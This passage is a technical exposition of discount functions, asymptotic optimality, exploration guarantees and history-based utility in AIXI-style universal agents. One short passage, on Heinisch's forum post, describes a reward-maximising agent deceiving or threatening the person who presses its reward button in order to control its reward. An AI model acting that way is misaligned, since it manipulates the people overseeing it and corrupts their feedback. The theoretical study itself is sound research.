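The threshold found earlier for waiting one more step implies that an agent with geometric weights takes the delayed prize at the first step k where k + 1 ≥ 1/√(1 − γ). For γ = 0.95, the agent takes the prize at step 4 and receives a reward of 4/5.

A quadratic agent takes the prize immediately, because the weighted reward is 1/2 · 1/2 = 0.25 at step 1 and would be 1/6 · 2/3 = 0.11 at step 2. The same agent waits if the offer first appears later in its life. The table gives the step, counted from when the offer appears, at which each agent takes the prize if it again grows from 1/2.

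| Discount | Offer at age 1 | At age 10 | At age 100 | At age 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Quadratic | 1 | 2 | 7 | 22 |
| Power, β = 1.1 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 30 |

The quadratic agent follows the same plan at these ages. Its discount weights are assigned to fixed time steps, so at step 1 it already planned to wait for any such offer at step 1,000.

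At age 1,000, the agent with β = 1.1 has a half-weight horizon of about a million steps, compared with 1,000 for the quadratic agent, yet it waits only a third longer. Whether an agent waits one more step depends on how much the discount weight falls from one step to the next. At that age, the weight falls by 0.11 per cent per step for β = 1.1 and by 0.2 per cent for the quadratic agent.

The effective horizon matters more when a choice affects every later reward, as in Legg's comparison of the steady agent and the searching agent. With β = 1.1, about 60 per cent of the weight falls after step 90, so searching is better from the start. With quadratic weights, only 1/91 of the weight falls after step 90. If the same choice arises at step k under quadratic weights, the share of the remaining weight that falls after 90 further steps is k/(k + 90), and searching becomes better once k is above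 72.

### Reasons for discounting

The clearest justification for geometric weights, which Hutter also gives, is a constant and known risk of death. The discount factor γ is then the chance of surviving each step, so 0.95 is right for an agent that will live for 20 steps on average. But the designer seldom knows this probability, and the agent's mixture may already contain environments that end. Counting the same risk in both the discount and the mixture would give an effective factor of 0.9025, which shortens the half-weight horizon from 14 steps to 7.

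Interest provides another argument for geometric weights. If money earns 5 per cent per period, 1 dollar in the next period is worth 1/1.05, or about 0.95 dollars, today. This argument depends on being able to invest what one receives early, but AIXI's reward is a number that it cannot save or lend. If the environment does contain something to invest in, the returns appear in later rewards, which the planning formula already includes without a discount.

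Hutter also gives a practical reason for discounting. A designer usually doesn't want the agent to delay a good result for a marginal improvement, as an agent with a long fixed lifetime does in the delayed prize example. Discounting prevents this, but the designer has to decide how small an improvement must be to count as marginal.

Geometric weights remain the standard choice, but their fixed time scale is too short for some tasks and can leave a learning agent stuck with an inferior arm. Power weights have no fixed time scale. With quadratic weights, a reward at step 20 counts for about a quarter of one at step 10, and a reward at step 2,000 for about a quarter of one at step 1,000. Power weights also hardly depend on the length of a step. If a designer halves every step, a geometric factor of 0.95 must become about 0.975 to preserve the agent's preferences, while the power weights can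 keep the same exponent β.

Hutter nevertheless concedes that "every damping introduces a time scale". With power weights, that scale is the agent's age, so it matters when counting starts. At step 1, a quadratic agent places half of its total weight on the first reward and 90 per cent on the first nine. It therefore makes any irreversible early decision with almost no regard for what comes after. If an operator trains the agent for 1,000 steps and then resets its clock, the agent becomes impatient again, so it would take the delayed prize at once instead of waiting until the 22nd step of the offer.

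In support of power weights, Hutter observed that people aged k years seldom seem to plan more than about k years ahead, but this gives no reason why an ideal agent should do the same. He thought such a horizon might serve all practical needs, but was uncomfortable with limiting the agent's foresight from the outset. The agent looks ahead by a multiple of its age, and he required this multiple to be modest because a large one would again need a justification.

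### The universal discount

In 2003 Hutter preferred to give step k the weight 2^−K(k). These weights have a finite sum for the same reason as the weights of environments in AIXI's prior. The designer has no parameter to set, although the weights, like the prior, depend on the choice of universal computer.

His main reason is that this discount gives the longest horizon for which the sum of rewards is certain to be finite and enumerable. A quantity is enumerable if a program can produce increasing lower bounds that converge to it. Any other enumerable weights with a finite sum are at most a constant times 2^−K(k), so no such discount can make the agent look substantially further ahead.

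For most step numbers k, the universal weight is close to a near-harmonic one. It is at least a constant times 1/(k log²k) for every k, and at most 1/k for most k. The exceptions are large numbers with short descriptions. The number 2^65,536, for example, has almost 20,000 decimal digits, but a short program can output it, so its universal weight is far greater than its near-harmonic weight.

These exceptions make the agent extremely farsighted. For any computable function f, adding a fixed number of bits to a program for k turns it into a program for f(k). The reward at step f(k) therefore has at least a fixed fraction of the weight of the reward at step k, however fast f grows.

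Hutter's other reason is that an agent with the universal discount can imitate less patient ones. To make it behave as if it had γ = 0.95, the operator scales down the reward at each step k so that, after the universal discount is applied, it is proportional to 0.95ᵏ. Bounded rewards rule out the reverse, because an agent with γ = 0.95 would value a reward at step 1,001 as highly as one at step 1 only if the later reward were about 2 × 10²² times as large.

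The main drawback is that K is not computable, so a program can find only lower bounds on the weights. When the agent compares rewards at two steps, an undiscovered shorter description of one of the step numbers may reverse the order of their weights. The agent therefore cannot always settle which action is better, even in an environment that it knows completely. An operator who wants to scale the rewards exactly has the same problem, because the scaling depends on the exact weights. Leike assumes a computable discount function for this reason, and that assumption rules out the universal one.

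The truncation bound still holds, but no program can use it to choose a search depth. Suppose a program could output, for every step k, a later step at which at most 1 per cent of the weight remaining at k is left. Applying it n times from step 1 would give a step at which at most 100⁻ⁿ of the total weight is left. But n and this program describe that step, and n needs only about 2 log₂ n bits. The step's own weight is therefore at least a constant times 1/n², which for large n is more than 100⁻ⁿ of the total, so no such program exists.

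The universal discount's weights also rise and fall irregularly, which can make an agent delay a reward that doesn't grow. Suppose the agent may collect a reward of 1 once, at a step of its choice. If the weights always fell, it would take the reward immediately, but under the universal discount it waits for whichever remaining step has the shortest description. If the current step is a nine-digit number with no pattern, the agent could wait until step 2^65,536, depending on the universal computer.

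*General Discounting versus Average Reward*, which Hutter published three years later, recommends quadratic discounting instead. The paper's reasons are that the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, that there is no artificial time scale, and that power weights have a special position in its theorems on average reward.

### Environments with a bounded total reward

Legg and Hutter removed the discount function by restricting the environments. They wanted a formal measure of intelligence, defined as an agent's expected total reward across all computable environments, each weighted by 2⁻ᴷ. A discount function would have been a free parameter in this measure, so two people using different discounts could have ranked the same agents differently.

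Legg observes that discounting keeps the total reward finite and expresses a preference between earlier and later rewards. Discounting is unnecessary for either purpose if the measure includes only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. An agent's value is then the expected sum of its undiscounted rewards.

He argues that this loses no generality in preferences over time. Any environment with rewards between 0 and 1 can be given a bounded total by multiplying each reward by a computable weight, where the weights add up to at most 1. The class therefore contains a version of every task for every such choice of weights. An agent has to infer from experience how quickly the rewards in its own environment fade, as it infers everything else about it.

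Legg acknowledges that the extra condition on the environments is a drawback. It excludes even a lever that gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, since the total passes 1 at the third pull. The forum post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* objects that a bound on total future reward does not reflect reality, and that the difference might be infinitely important. The post attributes the bound to AIXI itself, which usually has a horizon or a discount function instead. A commenter replies that without a bound one might have to compare infinities.

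The reply is a reason to have some restriction, but not this one in particular. To include Legg's steady agent and searching agent in the measure, someone has to scale their rewards down to a finite total. With geometric scaling, the searching agent scores higher than the steady agent if the factor is above 0.991 and lower if it is below. Whoever writes the reward rule, rather than the agent, therefore chooses between early and late reward. The measure avoids this choice by averaging over all the scalings, but a designer with one particular task in mind has to make it.

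Bounding the total reward also guarantees less than a discount function does. The delayed prize belongs to the class because its total reward is less than 1, yet it has no best policy. This matters for an agent that is supposed to maximise the total, but not for a measure that scores given agents, because each of them has a finite expected total. The maximising agent also has no effective horizon, because whatever step m it stops planning at, an environment can give all its reward after m.

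The choice of horizon or discounting was still open more than twenty years after Hutter first described it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), which Hutter and Legg co-wrote, lists a time horizon or discounting scheme among the core assumptions of AIXI, along with a computable environment and the universal prior. It adds that the trade-off between early and late reward has no unique optimal solution for tasks without a fixed end.

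## Which discount functions let the agent learn to act well

A mixture agent explores only when it expects the information to increase its weighted reward, so its discount function also determines how much it learns about its environment.

### When the agent stops exploring too early

In the untested-arm example, where w is the probability that the arm is good, an agent with a fixed lifetime tries the arm if more than (1 − w)/w steps are left. Under a discount function, the ratio Γₖ/γₖ takes the place of the number of steps left, so trying the arm at step k is better than never trying it if

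Γₖ/γₖ > (1 − w)/w

With geometric weights, the left side is 1/(1 − γ) at every age.

| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | The agent tries the arm if w is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.091 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.048 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.0010 |

If w is 0.01, an agent with γ = 0.95 does not try the arm at step 1. It never tries the arm later either, because neither w nor the agent's horizon changes. If the untested arm is good, the agent earns 0.5 per step forever instead of 1. A higher γ lowers the threshold for w but never to zero, so for every γ below 1 there is a good arm that the agent never tries. If w is 2⁻ᴷ, an agent with γ = 0.95 never tests a hypothesis of five bits or more.

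With quadratic weights, Γₖ/γₖ is k + 1, so any arm with a positive w eventually becomes worth trying. For w = 0.01, trying the arm is better than never trying it from step 99 onwards. The agent still waits until about step 196, because until then the loss from the trial falls faster than the gain.

Bad luck can also make an agent abandon a good lever it has already tried. In the earlier example, A always pays 0.55, and B pays 1 with probability 0.9 in the generous environment and 0.1 in the stingy one. With γ = 0.9, the agent starts with B. If B pays 0, the generous environment's weight falls to 0.1. Even if one more pull of B would reveal which environment the agent is in, pulling B would be worth 0.18 + 9 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.55) = 5.445, while switching to A is worth 5.5. The agent therefore permanently stops pulling B as soon as the zeros outnumber the ones, which happens with probability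 1/9 in the generous environment.

In a bandit problem, an agent chooses between arms with unknown rewards. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* cites an established result that, for every discount factor γ below 1, the mixture agent can get stuck with an inferior arm.

### When the mixture agent learns as well as any policy could

In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter gave a general condition under which a mixture agent avoids this. He calls a policy self-optimising for a class of environments if its value approaches that of the informed agent in every environment in the class. If any policy is self-optimising for a class, so is that of the agent that plans in a mixture of the class.

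The proof compares the mixture agent with another policy that loses at most Δ in every environment, relative to the informed agent. The mixture agent maximises the weighted average of the values, so its weighted average loss is also at most Δ. Since no loss is negative, its loss in an environment of weight w is at most Δ/w. For example, if Δ is 0.001 and the true environment has weight 0.05, the mixture agent loses at most 0.02. As the agent ages, Δ approaches zero and the weight of the true environment almost surely stays above some positive number, so this bound approaches zero.

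The condition is demanding because the other policy must do well after whatever the mixture agent has done so far. The mixture agent's actions are hard to predict, so one usually has to prove this for every possible history.

Hutter proves that the agent learns to act well in ergodic Markov decision processes, in which some policy visits every state infinitely often, provided that γₖ₊₁/γₖ approaches 1. He compares the agent with a policy that acts at random for a while, estimates how likely each action is to lead to each state, and then follows the best plan for these estimates. The errors in the estimates shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of random steps.

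The condition on the weights ensures that the agent eventually loses little by acting randomly during the random phase. If neighbouring weights are almost equal, a fixed number of steps eventually accounts for a negligible share of the remaining weight. With quadratic weights, 100 random steps at age 10,000 account for about 1 per cent of the remaining weight, whereas with geometric discounting at γ = 0.95 they account for more than 99 per cent at every age.

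A long fixed lifetime gives a similar result. If the comparison policy explores for m^(2/3) of its m steps, the losses from exploring and from estimation errors are both of order m^(−1/3). For a lifetime of a million steps, this means 10,000 random steps and losses of the order of 1 per cent.

Bandits are ergodic, so a mixture agent with quadratic discount weights eventually does as well as if it knew the best arm. This only requires that the comparison policy exists; the agent does not need to imitate it or take random actions.

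### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

AIXI's class also contains non-ergodic environments. In 2010, Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments, which disproved Hutter's conjecture that it would at least act optimally on average in the long run. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that adding exploration can reduce this problem.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked whether any other agent could succeed in all deterministic computable environments. They defined two standards, based on the gap between the informed agent's value and the agent's own:

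- Strong asymptotic optimality: the gap approaches zero.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: the average of the gap over all steps so far approaches zero.

Both standards measure the gap only along the history the agent produces, so they are easier to meet than Hutter's self-optimising property, which requires success from every history.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that shows how strong and weak asymptotic optimality differ. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the agent pulls the worse arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With γ = 0.95, each of these mistakes lowers the value by at least 0.05. The mistakes never stop, so the agent is not strongly optimal, but they become rare enough for it to be weakly optimal.

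Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal if the discount function is computable. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. A run of "down" that covers more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight lowers the agent's value from 0.5 to at most 0.375. A strongly optimal agent can therefore complete only finitely many such runs, so there is a step T after which it never completes another.

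Another environment is the same up to step T, but completing such a run after T makes "down" give a reward of 1 from then on. The agent never completes the run, so its experience is the same in both environments and its value is at most 0.5. An agent that always played "down" would have a value of at least 0.75. With γ = 0.95, the agent misses this reward because it never plays "down" six times in a row.

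The second environment is computable because T is a number in its program. T differs from agent to agent, so no single environment defeats every agent, but for each agent the class contains an environment that defeats it.

Computable deterministic policies fail even the weak standard. For each one, there is a computable environment that predicts the policy's next action and gives a reward of 1 for any other action. The policy never gets a reward, although a reward of 1 is available at every step. Whether an incomputable policy can meet the standard depends on the discount function.

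### How long an exploration phase must last

An agent may have to explore for a substantial part of its effective horizon to discover a reward that matters to it. If the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, this exploration can take as long as the agent has already been running.

Lattimore and Hutter use this to show that no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal with quadratic weights. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0.25, and the agent explores by playing "down" from step 1,000 to step 2,000. From step 1,000 to step 1,500, its value is at least 1/16 below the optimum. These steps are a quarter of the first 2,000, so the average gap over those 2,000 steps is at least 1/64.

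The same calculation applies to a run from any step t to step 2t. If the agent makes infinitely many such runs, the average gap cannot approach zero. If it eventually stops making them, there is an environment in which a later run would have made "down" give a reward of 1. In that environment, always playing "down" has a value of at least 0.625, while the agent's value is at most 0.5.

With geometric weights, the length of exploration needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow, so the agent can explore less and less often. Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent for this case. It keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and normally plans in the first one that fits its history. At step n, with probability 1/n, it starts a burst of log n random actions. With natural logarithms, the agent starts about 14 bursts in its first million steps and spends about 100 steps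 exploring.

The bursts continue forever and become arbitrarily long. If the agent's current model keeps leading to poor actions, the agent will eventually happen to follow the best plan during a burst for long enough to prove the model wrong. It then moves to the next environment on its list that fits its observations. It can never move past the true environment, so it changes its model only finitely often.

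Isolated random actions would not be enough. If the agent explored independently at each step n with probability 1/n, the chance of six exploratory steps in a row would fall like 1/n⁶, so such runs would almost surely occur only finitely often.

The guarantee does not bound how long the agent takes to learn. With γ = 0.95, the first 90 steps carry 99 per cent of the discount weight, but bursts of random actions reach this length only after about e⁹⁰ steps, or roughly 10³⁹. If the agent has two actions to choose from at each step, the chance that a 90-step burst matches a given plan is about 10⁻²⁷.

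Lattimore and Hutter expected their positive result to extend to horizons that grow logarithmically with age, and their negative result to horizons that grow at least in proportion to age. They left a complete classification open. Lattimore's 2013 thesis covers more of the cases in between with an agent called BayesExp, which spends some phases trying to gain as much information as possible. According to Leike and colleagues, BayesExp is weakly optimal, even in stochastic environments, if the effective horizon grows more slowly than age.

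Hutter's theorem on ergodic processes requires a growing horizon, while these results limit how fast it may grow. They differ because they cover different environments. The time needed to explore a fixed, finite process does not depend on the agent's age, but the class of all computable environments also includes ones where rewards become available only after a run as long as the agent's horizon.

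Replacing the discount function with a limit on total reward, as in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, doesn't help. Lattimore and Hutter note that all their negative results still hold in that setting, but their positive result does not.

Smaller classes allow stronger guarantees. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) describes an agent that eventually acts optimally at every step in any finite class of deterministic environments. The agent plans for whichever remaining environment offers the highest value. It either receives the rewards it expects or rules that environment out, and it can rule out only finitely many.

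### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, makes an agent test hypotheses that a mixture agent would ignore. The agent draws one environment at random, with each environment's probability equal to its current weight. It follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, then draws again using the updated weights.

With w = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the mixture agent never tries the untested arm. A Thompson sampling agent has about a 1% chance on each draw of sampling the environment in which the arm is good. If it follows each draw for 90 steps, it first tries the arm after about 9,000 steps on average.

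Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between this agent's value and the informed agent's approaches zero, a property they call asymptotic optimality in mean. Their theorem applies to any countable class of environments, deterministic or stochastic, that contains the true one, and to any discount function with a finite sum. The horizon may grow at any rate, but the agent must follow each draw for long enough that the share of discount weight beyond that period shrinks towards zero as the agent ages.

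Leike explains the result by comparing the reward each candidate predicts with the reward available in the true environment. If the best policy for the drawn candidate also does well in the true environment, the agent already acts well. If the candidate predicts more reward than is available, the agent receives less than expected and lowers the candidate's weight. A candidate that predicts too little reward loses weight when the agent follows a better candidate and receives more than the first one predicted.

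Following each draw for a whole horizon serves the same purpose as a burst of exploration. Suppose only one environment, with weight 0.01, has an arm that gives a reward after six pulls in a row. An agent that drew again at every step would have to draw this environment six times in a row, which has probability 10⁻¹².

This commitment also prevents strong optimality. Leike and colleagues describe a class of environments in which a safe action gives a reward of 0.5, and a two-step detour gives no reward unless it opens up after some unknown time step. The agent has to check the detour repeatedly, because it might have opened since the last visit. Once the agent has taken the first step, it also takes the second, although turning back would be better if the detour never opens. With γ = 0.95, the agent loses at least 0.024 in value each time, and this happens infinitely often. The agent can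 still be optimal in mean because the probability that it is on a detour at any given time step approaches zero.

Exploring in this way can lose a lot of reward. Suppose one arm is known to give a reward of 0.99, and one of 100 others gives 1 while the rest give 0. Over 100 steps, the mixture agent stays with the known arm and gets 1 less in total than the informed agent. An agent that uses Thompson sampling tries about 50 arms before it finds the best one, and gets about 50 less.

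### Mistakes the agent can recover from

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with an informed agent in the same situation. If the agent has fallen into a trap, where no action leads to any reward, the informed agent could do no better. The trapped agent is therefore acting optimally, as *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent must even explore the traps, because any of them might contain a hidden reward.

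Regret is a stricter measure because it compares the agent with the best policy from the first step. Regret over m steps is the highest expected total reward of any policy minus the agent's expected total reward, both undiscounted. If regret grows more slowly than m, the average regret per step approaches zero.

No agent can achieve this in every environment. Suppose one door leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to 0 at every later step, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Whatever it does, its expected loss is at least half the available reward in one of the two possible arrangements.

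Leike and colleagues therefore assume that the environment is recoverable. However badly an agent acted before step t, if it switches to the optimal policy at t, the difference between its expected value from then on and that of an agent that acted optimally all along must shrink to zero as t grows.

Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discount function. Suppose repairing the worst mistake always takes 10 steps without reward. With γ = 0.95, these steps account for 40 per cent of the remaining discount weight at every age of the agent, so the environment is not recoverable. With a weight of e^(−√k)/√k at step k, they account for about 5 per cent at age 10,000 and 0.5 per cent at age one million, and the share keeps falling towards zero, so the environment is recoverable.

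In a recoverable environment, every policy that is optimal in mean, including Thompson sampling, has sublinear regret if the discount function also meets three conditions: all weights are positive, they never increase, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. The first two conditions ensure that the agent doesn't neglect some steps in favour of others. The third excludes quadratic weights, which make the horizon proportional to the agent's age, because the agent might then repeatedly spend a fixed share of that horizon exploring.

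Geometric weights meet all three conditions, but they make recoverability hard to satisfy because repairs would have to become ever faster.

Without recoverability, even the informed agent can have linear regret. Suppose its first action determines whether it receives a reward of 0.52 at every step, or 1 at the first step and 0.5 at every later step. With γ = 0.95, the second option has a normalised discounted value of 0.525, compared with 0.52 for the first. The agent therefore chooses the second option and receives 0.02 less at every later step than it would have under the first.

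### Random exploration with a bounded horizon

The proof against strong optimality relies on there being a step T after which the agent certainly never completes a long run of "down". A policy that acts partly at random may have no such step, because its probability of exploring can approach zero while it still explores infinitely often.

In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), Cohen, Catt and Hutter used this to build Inq, an agent that is strongly optimal in all computable stochastic environments. Inq usually takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under its mixture. Sometimes it instead takes a step of an expedition, an m-step plan that maximises the information it expects to gain about its environment.

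At each step, the probability of following a particular m-step expedition is proportional to its expected information gain, but never more than 1/(m²(m+1)). Inq decides again at every step whether to continue. For a six-step expedition, the limit is 1/252 per step, so the chance of choosing it six times in a row is at most about 1 in 2.6 × 10¹⁴. If Inq instead committed to whole expeditions, its value would drop each time it started a long one, as a Thompson sampling agent's does.

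Inq's prior has finite entropy, so Inq has only a finite amount of information to gain. The expected gain from further exploration therefore approaches zero, and so does the probability of exploring.

The theorem requires a bounded horizon, meaning that for every share ε, there is a fixed number of steps that, at every time step, covers all but ε of the remaining weight. Geometric weights satisfy this condition, while power weights and e^(−√k)/√k do not. An agent with geometric weights can therefore learn to act optimally if it explores more than its discounted reward would justify.

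Cohen and colleagues also describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, citing Leike and colleagues, who had explicitly left that question open.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, obtain a related guarantee for an agent that has no model of its environment. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the discounted reward that will follow each action over a fixed number of steps, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction.

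AIQI also keeps exploring by taking random actions at a constant rate, so it may always remain slightly below the optimum. For any positive ε, suitable settings ensure that this gap eventually stays below ε. Kim and Lee point out that no deterministic policy can guarantee this for an ε below 1/4, which follows from the example with "up" and "down". Their proof for AIQI assumes that its set of candidate predictors contains the correct one. This is a strong assumption, because the correct prediction depends on what AIQI will do later.

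The table compares the guarantees for three discount functions.

| Guarantee | Geometric | e^(−√k)/√k | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mixture agent learns to act optimally in every class of ergodic Markov decision processes | no | yes | yes |
| A weakly optimal policy exists for all deterministic computable environments | yes | yes | no deterministic one |
| Thompson sampling is optimal in mean | yes | yes | yes |
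| Inq is strongly optimal | yes | not proven | not proven |
| Thompson sampling has sublinear regret | only if repairs become ever faster | yes, in recoverable environments | not proven |

These results favour a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. They count against the quadratic weights that *General Discounting versus Average Reward* recommends, at least for an agent that must learn in all computable environments.

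### Average and discounted value in the long run

Regret gives every reward the same weight, but these agents maximise discounted reward. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* proves that, if the discount weights never increase, the long-run average reward and the limit of the discounted value are equal when both exist.

The limit of the average reward and the limit of the discounted value can each exist without the other. The rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … have a limiting average of 1/2, but with geometric weights their discounted value keeps alternating between 1/(1 + γ) and γ/(1 + γ), which are 0.513 and 0.487 for γ = 0.95.

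The doubling runs are an example of the opposite case: under near-harmonic weights their discounted value converges, although their average has no limit.

Which limit guarantees the other depends on how the agent's age compares with Γₖ/γₖ, or in other words on the ratio kγₖ/Γₖ.

| Discount | kγₖ/Γₖ as k grows | If the average converges, does the discounted value? | If the discounted value converges, does the average? |
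|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | grows without limit | not always | yes |
| Power, with exponent β | approaches β − 1 | yes | yes |
| Near-harmonic | approaches 0 | yes | not always |

The discounted value converges to the same limit as the average if this ratio stays below some fixed number c. The proof rewrites the discounted value as a combination of averages over longer and longer periods. If all these averages are within ε of their limit, the discounted value is within (1 + 2c)ε of it. For quadratic weights, c is 1, so if the averages are within 0.01 of the limit, the discounted value is within 0.03. For γ = 0.95, the ratio is already 50 at step 1,000, and the same calculation gives a bound of 1.01, which is useless.

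The converse holds if the ratio stays above some fixed positive number. If a non-increasing discount function violates either condition, the corresponding implication fails for some reward sequence.

Power discounting is the boundary because its horizon is proportional to the agent's age, which makes the following two requirements the same. The average reward can converge only if each run of equal rewards becomes short compared with the agent's age, and the discounted value can converge only if each run becomes short compared with the horizon.

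If the weights may rise and fall, the average reward and the discounted value can have different limits. Suppose the reward is 1 at odd steps and 0 at even ones, and the agent gives weight only to even steps. The average tends to 1/2, but the discounted value is always 0. The limits can also differ when the weights vary smoothly. For example, if the weight at step k is (2 + cos(π√(2k)))/k² and the rewards alternate between runs of 1s and runs of 0s, each one step longer than the previous run, the average tends to 1/2 and the discounted value to about 0.18.

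The implication from discounted value to average reward is the useful one for a learning agent. Leike and colleagues adapt Hutter's proof of it for their regret theorem, so the theorem also requires that the discount weights never increase and that the horizon's growth is limited.

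## Utility over whole histories instead of discounted reward

The rules so far give the agent a reward at each step and combine the rewards over time. A designer can instead assign a single number u, the utility, to each complete history, the endless sequence of everything the agent does and perceives. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected u under its mixture. It needs no discount function, because the value of u already reflects when good things happen.

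Heinisch's forum post *Universal agents and utility functions* proposed replacing discounted reward with utility over whole histories, because an agent that maximises reward has an incentive to control the source of the reward. For example, it may deceive or threaten a person who rewards it by pressing a button. A utility function can refer directly to the patterns that the designer values, but the designer has to describe them in advance, which Heinisch concedes is harder than giving out rewards as events unfold. One commenter objects that the agent still has only its sensory data to distinguish real success from apparent success. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (Mennen, 2012) goes further and lets utility depend on the program that runs the environment and on the agent's actions, so it can cover things the agent never observes.

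Heinisch kept a moving horizon, in which the agent at step k counts only the steps up to mₖ, but called this assumption very problematic. Mennen objected that a history cut off at mₖ leaves out later actions that its utility depends on, and therefore let the agent evaluate infinite histories.

### A truncation point for every error

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) requires the utility function u to be continuous. This means that, among all histories that share the first n steps of a given history, the highest and lowest utilities both approach the utility of that history as n grows. The gap between them, which we call the spread, measures how much the utility can still vary after n steps.

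Suppose an agent is searching for an object. Its utility is 1/s if it first finds the object at step s, and 0 if it never does. After n steps without success, the utility can still range from 0 to 1/(n+1), a spread of 1/(n+1). Once the agent has found the object, the spread is 0. Under a discount function, by contrast, the total weight on future rewards depends only on the step number, not on what has happened.

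If the utility function is continuous, the first steps of any history determine its utility to within any given error ε > 0, but the number of steps needed may depend on the history. If there are also only finitely many actions and percepts, then for each ε, a single number of steps N is enough for every history.

We call a beginning open if its spread is greater than ε, and assume for contradiction that there are open beginnings of every length. If a beginning is open, so are all shorter beginnings of it. Each step has only finitely many possibilities, so we can choose a first step that starts infinitely many open beginnings, then a second step that continues infinitely many of those, and so on, as in the existence proof for discounted reward. This produces an infinite history whose beginnings are all open, which contradicts continuity. Some length N therefore has no open beginnings.

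The proof fails if there are infinitely many possible percepts. Suppose the first percept is a whole number n, and the utility u is 1 if the agent presses a button at step n and 0 otherwise. The first n steps determine the utility of any history that begins with n, so u is continuous, but no fixed number of steps N is enough for every n.

An agent can therefore plan only N steps ahead and value each N-step history at the lowest utility it could still lead to. By the same argument as for truncated discounting, this loses at most ε.

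Discounted reward is a special case of a continuous utility function over whole histories, meaning one that gives nearly equal utility to any two histories that share enough of their first steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discounted sum is divided by the total weight Γ₁, the values of two histories that share their first n steps differ by at most Γₙ₊₁/Γ₁, where Γₖ is the sum of the discount weights from step k onward. This bound is at most 0.01 after 90 shared steps with geometric discounting at γ = 0.95, and after 99 with the quadratic weights 1/(k(k+1)).

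Conversely, a sum of rewards can represent any continuous utility function if the reward may depend on the whole history. The reward at each step is then the increase in the lowest utility still possible. These increases, added to the lowest utility possible at the start, sum to u without discounting. In the search example, the agent receives 1/s when it finds the object and 0 at every other step. This partly answers a question in *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* about whether AIXI could use utility functions instead of rewards, and whether the two versions would be equivalent.

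### Impatience within the utility function

A continuous utility function makes the agent impatient in the long run. If one history contains a single reward, at step n, and another is identical except that it contains none, the two share a longer beginning as n grows. By continuity, the difference between their utilities must shrink to zero. The agent therefore cannot value a single reward equally at every step unless that value is zero.

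Continuity does not determine how quickly the value falls. In the search example, the designer could replace 1/s with 1/log₂(s+1), which is also continuous. The truncation point for an error of 0.01 would then rise from 99 steps to about 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰. By choosing u, the designer therefore also decides how quickly the value falls, which a discount function would otherwise determine.

A fixed utility function u avoids the changes of plan that a moving horizon can cause. It ranks complete histories the same way at every age, so a policy that is best at the start remains best later, except possibly after histories that had probability zero.

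### A bounded utility function with no best policy

The delayed prize shows what can go wrong without continuity. The utility is k/(k+1) if the agent takes the prize at step k, and 0 if it never does. This function is bounded and depends only on the agent's actions.

| History | Steps in common with never taking the prize | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Take it at step 10 | 9 | 0.909 |
| Take it at step 100 | 99 | 0.990 |
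| Take it at step 1,000 | 999 | 0.999 |
| Never take it | all | 0 |

As the agent takes the payoff later and later, the histories approach the one in which it never takes the payoff. Their utilities approach 1, but the utility of never taking it is 0, so u is discontinuous there. However long the agent has waited, the utilities of its possible futures still have a spread of 1, so no truncation point can guarantee an error below 1. As with undiscounted reward, there is no best policy.

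Mennen uses almost the same example. An agent that always chooses the action with the highest upper limit on later utility waits at every step and gets 0. Mennen suggests a fallback in which the agent chooses a policy at step 1 that is within a small ε of the upper limit, and follows it forever. The agent has to keep that policy because, if it chose again at each step with ε = 0.01, it could plan at every step k to take the prize at step k + 100, and so never take it.

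### Which jumps are harmless

A best policy can exist even if u is not continuous. Suppose never taking the prize had a utility of 2 instead of 0. Utility would still jump in the limit, but upwards, and never taking the prize would be the best policy.

An upper semicontinuous u is enough. This means the highest utility still possible after n steps approaches the utility of the actual history as n grows, while the lowest may stay below it.

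To see why this condition suffices, let uₙ be the highest utility still possible after n steps, and let V be the least upper bound on expected utility over all policies. Maximising the expectation of uₙ is a finite problem, so it has a best policy pₙ. Since uₙ is never below u, the expected uₙ under pₙ is at least V. As in the existence proof for discounted reward, a subsequence of these policies agrees with some policy p over longer and longer stretches.

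For any fixed step m and any n above m, pₙ also gives an expected uₘ of at least V, because uₘ is never below uₙ. The limit policy p acts the same as some of these policies up to step m, so its expected uₘ is at least V. As m grows, uₘ falls to u, so the expected utility of p is V.

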